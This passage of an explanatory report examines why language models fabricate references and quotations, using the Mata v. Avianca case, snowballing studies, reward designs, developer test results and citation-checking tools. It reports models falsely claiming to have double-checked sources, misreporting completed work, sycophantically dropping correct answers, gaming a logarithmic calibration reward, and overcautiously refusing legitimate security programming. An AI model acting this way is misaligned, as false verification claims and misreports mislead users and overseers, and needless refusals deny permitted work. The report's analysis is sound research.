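| Where the errors occur | More in long documents and between similar passages | More in awkward sentences, which come out smoother |
| Effect of rewarding exact quotations in post-training | Small | Large |

A second set of documents would contain well-known sentences with one word changed in each. If the models restored the original word, parametric memory would be overriding the text, a different problem from the other two. The reward test in the last row also needs a control group trained the same way but rewarded for something unrelated to quotation.

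An easier first step is to use the questions and code that Zhang and colleagues have already released. Haiku 4.5 produced about 240 quotations that failed the check. Someone could run the model again and compare each failed quotation with the nearest sentence in the guidelines. If most were fluent rewordings of the right sentence, that would favour learned rewriting as the explanation. If most were fragments joined from different sentences, that would suggest the model had failed to track its position in the text.

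## Why a model insists on a false quotation when challenged

In 2023 the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had given him was real, and it replied that it was. No such decision exists. Schwartz was representing Roberto Mata, who said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight. Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late, so Schwartz looked for decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had extended the deadline.

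Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) sets out the prompts. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue the point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT made them up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, carried the docket number of an unrelated case. Its text also attributed a quotation to a real Supreme Court decision that does not contain it.

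Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the decisions themselves. According to his sworn declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reproduces, ChatGPT responded each time with a "brief excerpt" that included a case caption, legal analysis and further citations. After the court ordered copies of the cases, he asked again, and his firm filed the partial texts that ChatGPT produced.

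*Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) includes the lawyer's screenshots of his challenge to ChatGPT about *Varghese*, one of the fake cases. ChatGPT first replied that the case was real. When asked for its source, it apologised for earlier confusion and wrote that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. It added that the other cases were real too.

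Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he challenged ChatGPT. His first affidavit implied that its assurances had misled him. He later said that he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the answer was false. Castel found that the changing story damaged his credibility, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the filings. The screenshots are therefore good evidence of how ChatGPT answered a challenge, but they don't establish that its answer led to the filing.

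### The earlier answer is part of the text

When challenged, a model continues the whole conversation, which now includes its own false claim. Willison argues that ChatGPT's reply was a likely continuation. People who are asked whether they are sure often say they have double-checked, and he bets the training text contains many such exchanges.

People also usually cite things that exist, which makes "yes" a good prediction even for a model with some sign that a reference is unfamiliar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of the references people question in the training text are real. Suppose also that the model has an internal signal that flags 80% of fabricated references and 20% of real ones. A flagged reference then still has an 83% chance of being real:

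0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83

If 30% of the model's own references are fabricated, the chance that a flagged one is real is only 37%. A model that has learned how reliable people's references are, and applies that rate to its own, will therefore confirm many that it made up. Training on its own answers could teach it how often it fabricates references, so this part of the problem looks correctable.

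The wording of a challenge can reinforce the error. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes some repeated errors to false premises or wrong answers in the conversation, which strengthen the model's association with the false output. A user who asks "Is *Varghese* a real case?" puts the invented name into the context window again.

### Claims to have checked

ChatGPT had not double-checked anything and, as Willison points out, had no way to do so. A model without search has no record of looking anything up, so it produces the words "I double-checked" the same way it produces an author's name. The same words can be true when a model with web search has run a search.

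Even a correct retraction can contain a false account of this kind. When Willison asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of *Varghese* on May 27, 2023, it sometimes wrote a realistic fake summary and sometimes apologised that it "couldn't find any information" about the case. The case does not exist, so the retraction was correct, but ChatGPT had not run the search it described. The same model can also stand by an invention or retract it, depending on which tokens the software happens to pick.

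Newer models have made similar claims. One user of o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, said it claimed to have needed a whole weekend to read documents it had processed in 36 seconds. A reward for pleasing users seems unlikely to produce that claim, since most people would prefer the faster reading. Imitation of human writing is a better explanation, because a person given the same documents might well have said it truthfully. But this is only one user's experience, and post-training may have rewarded detailed accounts of work without anyone checking whether the work took place.

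### Whether one error leads to another

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) introduced three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with at least one false claim. When the models judged those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. These results suggest that The New Republic's explanation of the Mata case that same year, that generative AI "does not actually know anything", is too simple.

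Researchers call it *snowballing* when a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others it would otherwise have avoided. The finding suggests that a user should ask the model about a doubtful claim in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the reply.

Snowballing explains less when the model never knew the answer, as in the replaced-first-error test by Sadi and colleagues. Still, a model can withdraw a false reference without knowing the right one, as long as it recognises that it has no good basis for the one it gave.

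Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect within long factual answers. In Alibaba's smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-weight version, it was 1.71 times as likely. Chakrabarti concludes from this that bigger models are less reliable, but his figures also show an advantage for bigger models.

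| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported claim | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 74% | about 80% |
| 8 billion weights | 29% | about 50% |

The last column multiplies the rate after a supported claim by the reported ratio. The larger model makes fewer unsupported claims whether the earlier claim was supported or not. An early error increases its rate by a larger factor because the rate is lower to begin with.

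The pattern might also arise because some topics are harder than others. Chakrabarti reduced this problem by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but neighbouring claims may still concern the same obscure detail. He also used a stronger model to adjust the weaker one's word choices where the two disagreed sharply. This removed 35% to 74% of later unsupported claims across six models. Some of that improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge, although he held the average disagreement between the models constant.

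His most relevant result for insistence concerns semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's repeated answers vary in meaning and is an outward sign of doubt. In the model with 8 billion weights, it averaged 0.255 for the first unsupported claim in a run and 0.167 for later ones, about a third lower. If the same holds when a user objects, semantic entropy will be lower when the model defends the reference than when it first invented it.

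### How hard it is to leave a wrong answer

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a model moves into a false answer easily but out of it only with difficulty. The evidence comes from 61 prompts, each run 20 times on one small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Of these prompts, 27 produced at least two right answers and at least two wrong ones. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model was right three times (Naypyidaw) and wrong 17 times, with answers such as Yangon.

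Akarlar then took eight of these prompts and copied the network's internal numbers from one run into another, just after the first generated token. Copying from a wrong run into a right one made the answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. Copying from a right run into a wrong one corrected the answer in at most 33.3%. The averages across all layers were 68.5% and 16.0%.

This difference may reflect the particular prompts more than wrong answers in general. When Akarlar reran the prompts without changing anything, only 10.4% of the answers were right. Since the model usually gets these prompts wrong, any disturbance might push it towards a wrong answer. To rule this out, Akarlar would have needed to disturb right answers with numbers from an unrelated run, but the published controls disturb only wrong answers.

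The correction rate also varies within the paper, which gives 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3% for the same layer and step. Each figure is based on 24 trials, so the number of corrections ranges from three to eight. The idea of commitment remains plausible, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

None of these three experiments includes a user who objects. They show what happens while a model continues its own text, but a challenge adds a new speaker and a new question. This could stop the model from building on its earlier errors, or it could prompt the model to add more.

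### Insistence and giving way

Assistants also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a correct answer when a user disputes it. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Both mistakes can happen because a model has too little evidence about the source and relies on the conversation instead.

Suppose a model adds up three influences when a user challenges a quotation. Evidence about whether the quotation is genuine can count for or against it, the model's earlier answer counts for it, and the user's objection counts against it. The model defends the quotation if the total is positive and withdraws it if the total is negative. In this invented example, the earlier answer adds 3 points. Evidence from memory adds 1 point if the quotation is genuine and subtracts 1 if it is false, while evidence from a document in the context window adds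 or subtracts 6.

| Challenge | Weight of the objection | Genuine quotation | False quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | −1 | 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, defended | −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, defended |
| "That is wrong. He never said it." | −5 | 1 + 3 − 5 = −1, withdrawn | −1 + 3 − 5 = −3, withdrawn |
| "Find the words in this document." | −1 | 6 + 3 − 1 = 8, defended | −6 + 3 − 1 = −4, withdrawn |

The same model reaffirms a false quotation after a mild question and retracts a genuine one after a firm denial. It can distinguish the two only if it has the source document. A model's confirmation or retraction when challenged is therefore weak evidence of whether a quotation is genuine.

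This account covers both failures, but it does not explain where the weights come from. Next-token prediction could pull the model toward its earlier answer, because text usually stays consistent with itself. Post-training could strengthen that pull, because a rater who doesn't look anything up may prefer a firm confirmation to an admission that the previous answer was worthless. But the same rater may like a reply that agrees with the user, so training on preferences could push in either direction.

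ChatGPT's reply to Schwartz apologised for earlier confusion, although its previous message had said that the case was real, and then repeated the claim. This suggests that post-training can teach a model to sound polite when challenged without teaching it when to change its answer.

The models from successive training stages in Naboulsi's study of fabricated references would allow a better test. Researchers could write conversations in which an assistant has just given a quotation, with half the quotations genuine and half invented. The base models and their later versions would then write the assistant's reply to a user who challenges the quotation. If next-token prediction causes insistence, the base models should already defend most of the false quotations. If post-training causes it, models should defend more of them at each later stage. Repeating the test with a third person supplying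 the same quotations would show how much the insistence depends on the quotation having come from the model's own earlier answer.

The researchers would have to count how often each model withdraws genuine quotations as well as false ones, since otherwise a model that withdraws everything would get a perfect score. They should also count replies that admit the error and offer a replacement. The model draws the replacement from the same memory, on a subject where it has already failed once, so the new quotation may well be made up too.

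### Challenges that supply evidence

Asking "Are you sure?" gives a model no new information except a hint that the user has doubts. Asking it to show a source it can't access can be worse. When Schwartz asked for the full decisions, the model invented longer texts, which looked more convincing than the bare citations because they included judges' names and legal reasoning.

A better challenge is to give the model the document and ask for the exact passage, while allowing it to answer that there isn't one. The model can then copy the passage instead of recalling it, and the leading models in *Verifiable by Construction* copied almost perfectly. The user should still search the document for the words, because a model can report finding wording that isn't there, as GPT-5 did in Verma's legal test.

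If the document isn't at hand, a failed search for it is better evidence than anything the model writes about it. Avianca's lawyers had told the court that they could not locate most of the cases, and Schwartz admitted to Castel that he had looked for *Varghese* himself and could not find it. He explained this away, testifying that he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed."

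## What firms achieve by training models to decline and to be accurate

Users can challenge a false reference only after the model has written it, but developers try to prevent it by training the model to know more or to decline when it would probably be wrong. Both approaches reduce errors. However, a model that learns to decline also declines some questions it would have answered correctly, so its error rate means little without the number of right answers.

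### Examples that teach a model to decline

The simplest method uses example answers. As Schulman pointed out, the people who write the examples can't see what a model has stored. They can get round this by questioning the model first:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, such as who wrote a certain paper.
2. Have the model answer it ten times.
3. If most of the answers are right, use the correct name as the example answer. If nearly all are wrong, use "I don't know who wrote that paper".
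4. Train the model on many such examples.

The examples now fit the model's knowledge instead of the expert's, but the model still has to learn the right pattern from them. If training ties refusal to the familiarity signal that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma, the model should also refuse appropriately on papers outside the examples. But if it learns to associate refusal with certain subjects, it may decline questions about hydrology that it could have answered.

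### Rewards that make declining better than guessing

Reinforcement learning scores whatever the model writes, so nobody has to decide in advance which questions the model should decline. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two scoring rules. Both give 1 for a right answer and −1 for an error, but the binary rule gives −1 for declining and the ternary rule gives 0.

Under the binary rule, declining scores the same as an error, so guessing is always better, however unlikely the guess is to be right. The ternary rule is equivalent to a 1-point penalty for errors in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, so a model does best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

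The model generates several answers to one question, and the training procedure makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The table shows how far each answer's reward is from the average in hypothetical groups of four answers.

| Four answers to one question | Binary rule | Ternary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, two declined | Wrong 0, declined 0 | Wrong −0.5, declined +0.5 |
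| Two right, two declined | Right +1, declined −1 | Right +0.5, declined −0.5 |
| Two right, two wrong | Right +1, wrong −1 | Right +1, wrong −1 |

When no answer in a group of attempts at the same question is right, the model learns nothing from the binary rule, because an invention and a refusal score the same. The ternary rule scores the refusal higher, but still discourages refusing when another attempt in the group succeeded. In the TruthRL experiments, refusals became more common where declining was the better reply, and rarer in groups that contained a right answer.

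The same change could improve the reward in Goyal's experiment with medical references, which gave −1 to an answer without references. If such an answer scored 0 instead, supplying references would raise the model's score only if at least roughly two thirds of them were real, rather than one third.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

A model can also answer and state how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is:

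R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p². For a reference that is 30% likely to be right, a stated confidence of 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while a confidence of 1 gives −0.4. Since p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

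Other penalties for miscalibration can undermine this second incentive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. If it replaces the squared penalty in the 30% example, honest confidence earns about −0.31, but a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial prediction task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was nearly perfect but its accuracy was 0%. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and calibration was still good.

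If each reference came with a well-calibrated confidence figure, readers could decide which ones to look up first. The false references would still be on the page, though, and anyone who copied one without its figure would lose the warning.

### Confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI described "confessions", a method for revealing failures after they happen. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, where it took shortcuts and what it was unsure of. Training rewards this report only for honesty. Admitting a fault does not reduce the reward for the answer, since a penalty would encourage the model to hide its faults.

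Suppose a user asks for three sources and the model has stored only two. It might invent the third and then report that it had no basis for that reference. The user benefits only if the software displays the report or deletes the reference. The method also works only for errors the model can detect, and it is likely to detect a wholly unfamiliar title more often than a wrong fourth author, because the evidence that models have an internal signal for the wrong author is much weaker.

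### What the developers report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures below are all self-reported, and newer models have since replaced some of those tested. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released new flagship models in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Google's report on the model puts the fall in hallucination rates at more than two thirds. He complains that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins, though his clearest example concerns sycophancy rather than hallucination. The reported fall also doesn't show how often Argon still hallucinates, since a fall of two thirds could be from 60% to 20% or from 3% to 1%. Mashable had earlier asked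 Google why its model cards for Gemini contained no hallucination data. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Google advertises a test of "unsupported claims" for the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the model on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI counts how many of the new answers contain any error and how many repeat the reported one. It reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI warns that the conversations are unusually difficult, so the rates overstate errors in ordinary use. The selection probably also exaggerates the new model's improvement, because earlier models had already failed on these conversations.

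Two other tests in the card are relevant to false claims to have checked something, such as ChatGPT's assurance to Schwartz. When OpenAI set tasks that needed a web search but broke the search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the fault about ten times as often as Astra did. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports of the work done, Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to discourage such claims, so the difference probably comes from training.

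The comparison for GPT-5, released in August 2025, comes from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, as reported in Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*. OpenAI used prompts that resembled real conversations, and a language model with web access judged the answers.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
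| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The headline's 40% reduction is about right when measured from GPT-5.1, which had done worse than GPT-5. The two rates fell by only 27% and 21% compared with GPT-5.

Anthropic's newer models haven't improved steadily either. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This resembles the finding from the work on internal signals that a model can contain a sign of doubt that doesn't affect its answer.

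These results concern facts and claims in general, or reports of work done. Anthropic's card for the earlier Mythos Preview includes separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises and "input hallucinations", but firms seldom publish figures on how often a model invents a reference or alters a quotation.

### Knowledge or refusal

AA-Omniscience, an independent index, shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. It consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which the model answers from memory. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, so it rewards the same policy as TruthRL's ternary rule.

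The index also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines as wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. The rate is easy to misread because a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong, and never declines, has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong.

Any two of the three measures give the full breakdown. The table's net scores are published, as are the right answers for Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5. The other figures are approximate and were calculated from published ones, using Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% in its case. The GPT-5.5 figures come from the April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, before the company removed questions that had become too easy.

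| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |

Carbon leads because it declines more questions. It gave about 9 percentage points fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but 17 points fewer wrong ones. If the two models know equally much, which is uncertain, Carbon would have gotten only about a third of the extra questions it declined right. Fable 5.1 was right on about three quarters of the questions it answered clearly, so Carbon seems to choose well which questions to decline. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a score of 48. At a slightly lower effort setting it got 66% right, so its profile is closer to Fable's than to Carbon's.

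The two causes are easier to separate in an earlier pair of Google models. In the April edition, Gemini 3 Pro got 56% right but was outside the top three on the net score, so it scored at most 20 and got at least 36% wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, 33, but was outside the top three for right answers, so it got at most 56% right and at most 23% wrong. Wrong answers therefore fell by at least 13 percentage points with no gain in right ones. Google DeepMind (2025) had advertised Gemini 3 Pro's progress in knowledge by reporting that accuracy on another set of short questions rose from 54.5% to 72.1%, but that figure doesn't show how often the model guessed.

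The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to rank models. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* for September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. A model that small can store few facts, so it presumably declined almost every question. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower rate, 4% against Carbon's 11%. Argon was also outside the top three on the net score, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

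### Whether the gains extend to references

A model may be good at declining factual questions and still invent references. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the index, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%, less than a third of GPT-5's rate. Yet it fabricated about a third of its references in the biomedical test, perhaps because requests for sources seldom contain an unfamiliar name that would trigger a refusal.

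UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report on an analysis of 50 failings and habits that researchers had documented in language models between late 2022 and late 2025. Owen Quinn of Stanford University and his co-authors ran the original prompts on 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. The newest models almost never cited a work that does not exist, and nearly half of the 50 failings and habits had mostly disappeared.

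That is hard to reconcile with the biomedical test, in which GPT-5.5 fabricated 14.5% of references. The newest models in Quinn's analysis came out after GPT-5.5 and may be better. But the old prompts may also be easier than filling a gap in a specialised paper, and developers have had years to correct failures that researchers published. Quinn's analysis is a blog post and was not peer reviewed. Topaz, who led the biomedical test, cautioned that fabricated references in published papers have kept rising since 2023, probably in part because people still use older models.

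### What the training costs

The clearest drawback of training models to decline is that they give fewer right answers, which lowers their plain accuracy. Plain accuracy can still favour guessing, as Kalai and colleagues warned. In April, GPT-5.5 had the most right answers of any model but came third on the net score, because it guessed at nearly all the questions it didn't get right.

Caution can also worsen the answers a model does give. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses. Sonnet 5 also refused legitimate requests more often in tests of security-related programming. Those refusals come from caution about misuse rather than ignorance, so they aren't a direct result of training a model to admit what it doesn't know.

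Training a model to reason may make it fabricate more if the rewards give no credit for declining to answer. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reports that o3, a reasoning model, hallucinated 33% of the time in OpenAI's own test, twice as often as its predecessor o1. o3 made more claims, so it got more right as well as more wrong. OpenAI did not know why. A binary reward could produce this pattern, but nobody has shown that it was the cause. The effect isn't inevitable, because Grok 4.20, also a reasoning model, had the lowest hallucination rate in the April edition of the index.

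### A rate that training can move

Neither next-token prediction nor the transformer design fixes the rate at which models fabricate. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro are built in the same way and know similar amounts, but they make errors at different rates. Carbon and Fable 5.1 also refuse at widely different rates. Google has not disclosed what it changed between its two models, so we can't tell from the figures which reward or examples were responsible. The figures are consistent with the theorem about rare facts, because its limit applies to a model that declines only as often as its training text does.

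They also do not show that errors can reach zero while a model remains useful. Carbon's results are good evidence that a model can decline questions without losing many right answers, since it gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5.5 on a harder set of questions, with about an eighth as many wrong ones. But Carbon still answered about one question in twenty wrongly, and its hallucination rate was higher than that of Argon, which answered fewer questions correctly.

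## What firms achieve with retrieval, copied quotations and outside checks

Training makes invented sources rarer but guarantees nothing about any single reference, so firms also build software around the model. Suppose a user asks what the invented historian Anna Keller concluded about an outbreak of plague, and wants a quotation and a reference. Her article contains the sentences "A grain ship probably brought the plague to the port. The harbour records that could confirm this are lost." A firm can design its system to handle the request in three ways:

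- **Retrieval.** Software finds the article and puts it in the context window. The model then writes the whole answer, including the quotation and the reference.
- **Pointing.** The model reads the article and writes an answer, but it identifies a sentence by its position instead of writing out a quotation. Software copies that sentence from the article.
- **Checking.** The model writes the whole answer. A separate program then searches the article for the quoted words and looks up the reference in an index such as Crossref.

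| Design | Fabricated reference | Metadata error | Misquotation | Misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Less likely | Less likely | Possible | Possible |
| Pointing | Ruled out for the sources it points to | Ruled out if the stored record is right | Ruled out in the copied text | Possible |
| Checking | Caught if the index is complete | Caught if the program compares every field | Caught if the program has the full text | Missed, unless a person or model reads the passage |

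### Retrieval without copying

With retrieval alone, the model might misquote Keller as writing that "a grain ship brought the plague to the port", leaving out her "probably" and overstating her conclusion. It could also add a second reference from memory.

Models with web search sometimes cite addresses that seem never to have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested links from ten older models and research systems. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links did not open and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Some of these may have been real pages that the archive missed. The rate was 3.5% for OpenAI's research system and 13.3% for Google's, so it depends heavily on how a firm connects the search to the writing.

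Models also make metadata errors when they use retrieval. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for complete references. The models searched the web for 97.4% of them, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from a different paper.

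The models got 92.7% of fields right for famous papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on what they learned in training, even when they can search. Poor search coverage of new papers may also contribute to the gap, and the firms' software doesn't show whether a model copied a field from a web page or recalled it. More searching did not guarantee better references. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources for each reference and Gemini 8, but Gemini got more fields right.

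### Legal research tools that retrieve real cases

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two firms that dominate legal research in the United States, advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of the firms' products on 202 preregistered legal questions and scored the answers by hand (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They counted an answer as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no source for its main claims.

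| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low largely because it left answers incomplete, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more places where an error could occur. The rates are per answer, so they don't show how often individual citations were wrong.

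In many of the published errors, the tool misreported a real case. Westlaw attributed a rule about repaying fraudulent loans to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite. It also stated that a court had recognised players' rights in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real case that another judge had decided.

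The Wilgarten answer was consistent with LexisNexis's promise if "hallucination-free" means only that the link leads to a real document. LexisNexis later released a second version of the tool, which the test did not cover, and said it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucination.

The order in which a system writes and cites may also matter. Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first, then added citations and left out any to cases marked as overruled. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law removed the citation that would have exposed the error.

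### Pointing to a passage and copying it

In 2025 Anthropic released a pointing feature for developers who build products on Claude. Its documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, describes how it works:

1. The developer supplies documents and switches citations on.
2. Software splits the text into sentences.
3. The model writes its answer. Where it relies on a document, it also outputs a citation, in a fixed format, that identifies one or more sentences.
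4. Software turns the citation into the text of those sentences and adds the document's number and the position of the passage.

Asked about Keller, the model might still write that she traced the plague to a grain ship. But the software would print her sentence, including the word "probably", below that claim, so the reader could see that the answer overstates what she wrote.

Because the smallest unit is normally a sentence, the model cannot drop a word from the middle of one. It can still point to an irrelevant sentence, or to the sentence about the ship while leaving out the next one, about the lost records. The protection covers only the copied text. If the model puts words in quotation marks within its own prose, it generates them as usual, so a product that shows users the prose without the copied passages gives them little protection against misquotation.

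The software extracts text from PDFs before splitting it, so any extraction error would appear in the copied quotation. It cannot cite scanned documents that contain only images of pages.

The idea predates Anthropic's product. Willison traces it to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting, and notes that building it used to take elaborate prompts and code. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the feature found more of the relevant passages, and cited them more precisely, than prompts that asked for citations.

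### Keeping bibliographic data out of the model's hands

References can work the same way. Because models often invent coauthors for real papers, Topaz and colleagues suggest that retrieval should supply the full bibliographic record instead of leaving the model to complete it. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) describes a design that prevents the model from writing the record at all.

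Szeider's software connects a model to DBLP, an index of more than six million computer-science publications. The model interprets a vague request such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", searches the index and selects a result by its DBLP key, a short identifier. The software uses the key to fetch the full reference, writes it straight to a file and sends the model only a confirmation and the file's location. If the model makes up a key, the fetch fails and the software reports an error.

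Szeider tested this three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 deliberately vague citations. In one comparison the model had only web search. In another it could search DBLP but wrote out the references itself.

| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the reference | DBLP search, software copies the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely right | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
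| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0.0% |
| Author list cut short | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes "corrected" unfamiliar names, changing Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad. Access to DBLP removed such errors even when the model wrote the reference itself. Not having the model write the reference mainly prevented omissions, such as a missing DOI or page number.

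The wrong paper was cited about as often as before, because the software copies whichever record the model selects. Szeider attributes these errors to vague requests that fit several papers, and expects fewer when the model can ask users which paper they mean. A user who doesn't notice the mistake gets a reference with correct details for the wrong paper, and any claim attached to it may well misrepresent that paper.

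Szeider built the software, and the test favours it because the correct answers came from DBLP. A reference copied from DBLP matched perfectly whenever the model chose the right paper, while a usable reference from a publisher's website could lose marks for an abbreviated name. The result is good evidence that copying prevents altered details, but the difference between 28.2% and 82.7% probably overstates the benefit for an ordinary author.

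### Checking what the model has written

In the checking design, a program searches Keller's article for "a grain ship brought the plague to the port" and doesn't find it. The system can then delete the quotation, flag it for the user or return it to the model for correction. Exact matching is reliable if the program has the right text and ignores harmless differences, such as curly versus straight quotation marks. However, a program that allows ellipses would accept the misleading cut "A grain ship … brought the plague to the port". Pointing to whole sentences would prevent that particular cut.

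Matching references is harder because titles and names vary in real bibliographies. A typical program scores each reference against its nearest match in an index. The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) labels a reference "existing" at 0.85 or above, "fabricated" below 0.60, and "unresolved" in between. When the researchers checked a sample, the "existing" label was right 97% of the time, "fabricated" 88% and "unresolved" 43%. Most of the errors in the unresolved group were fabricated references that resembled real ones enough to score above 0.60.

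The most useful test of such programs is *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), by Badalova and Mayr, who did not build any of them. They ran five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from unverifiable works to wrong DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
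|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

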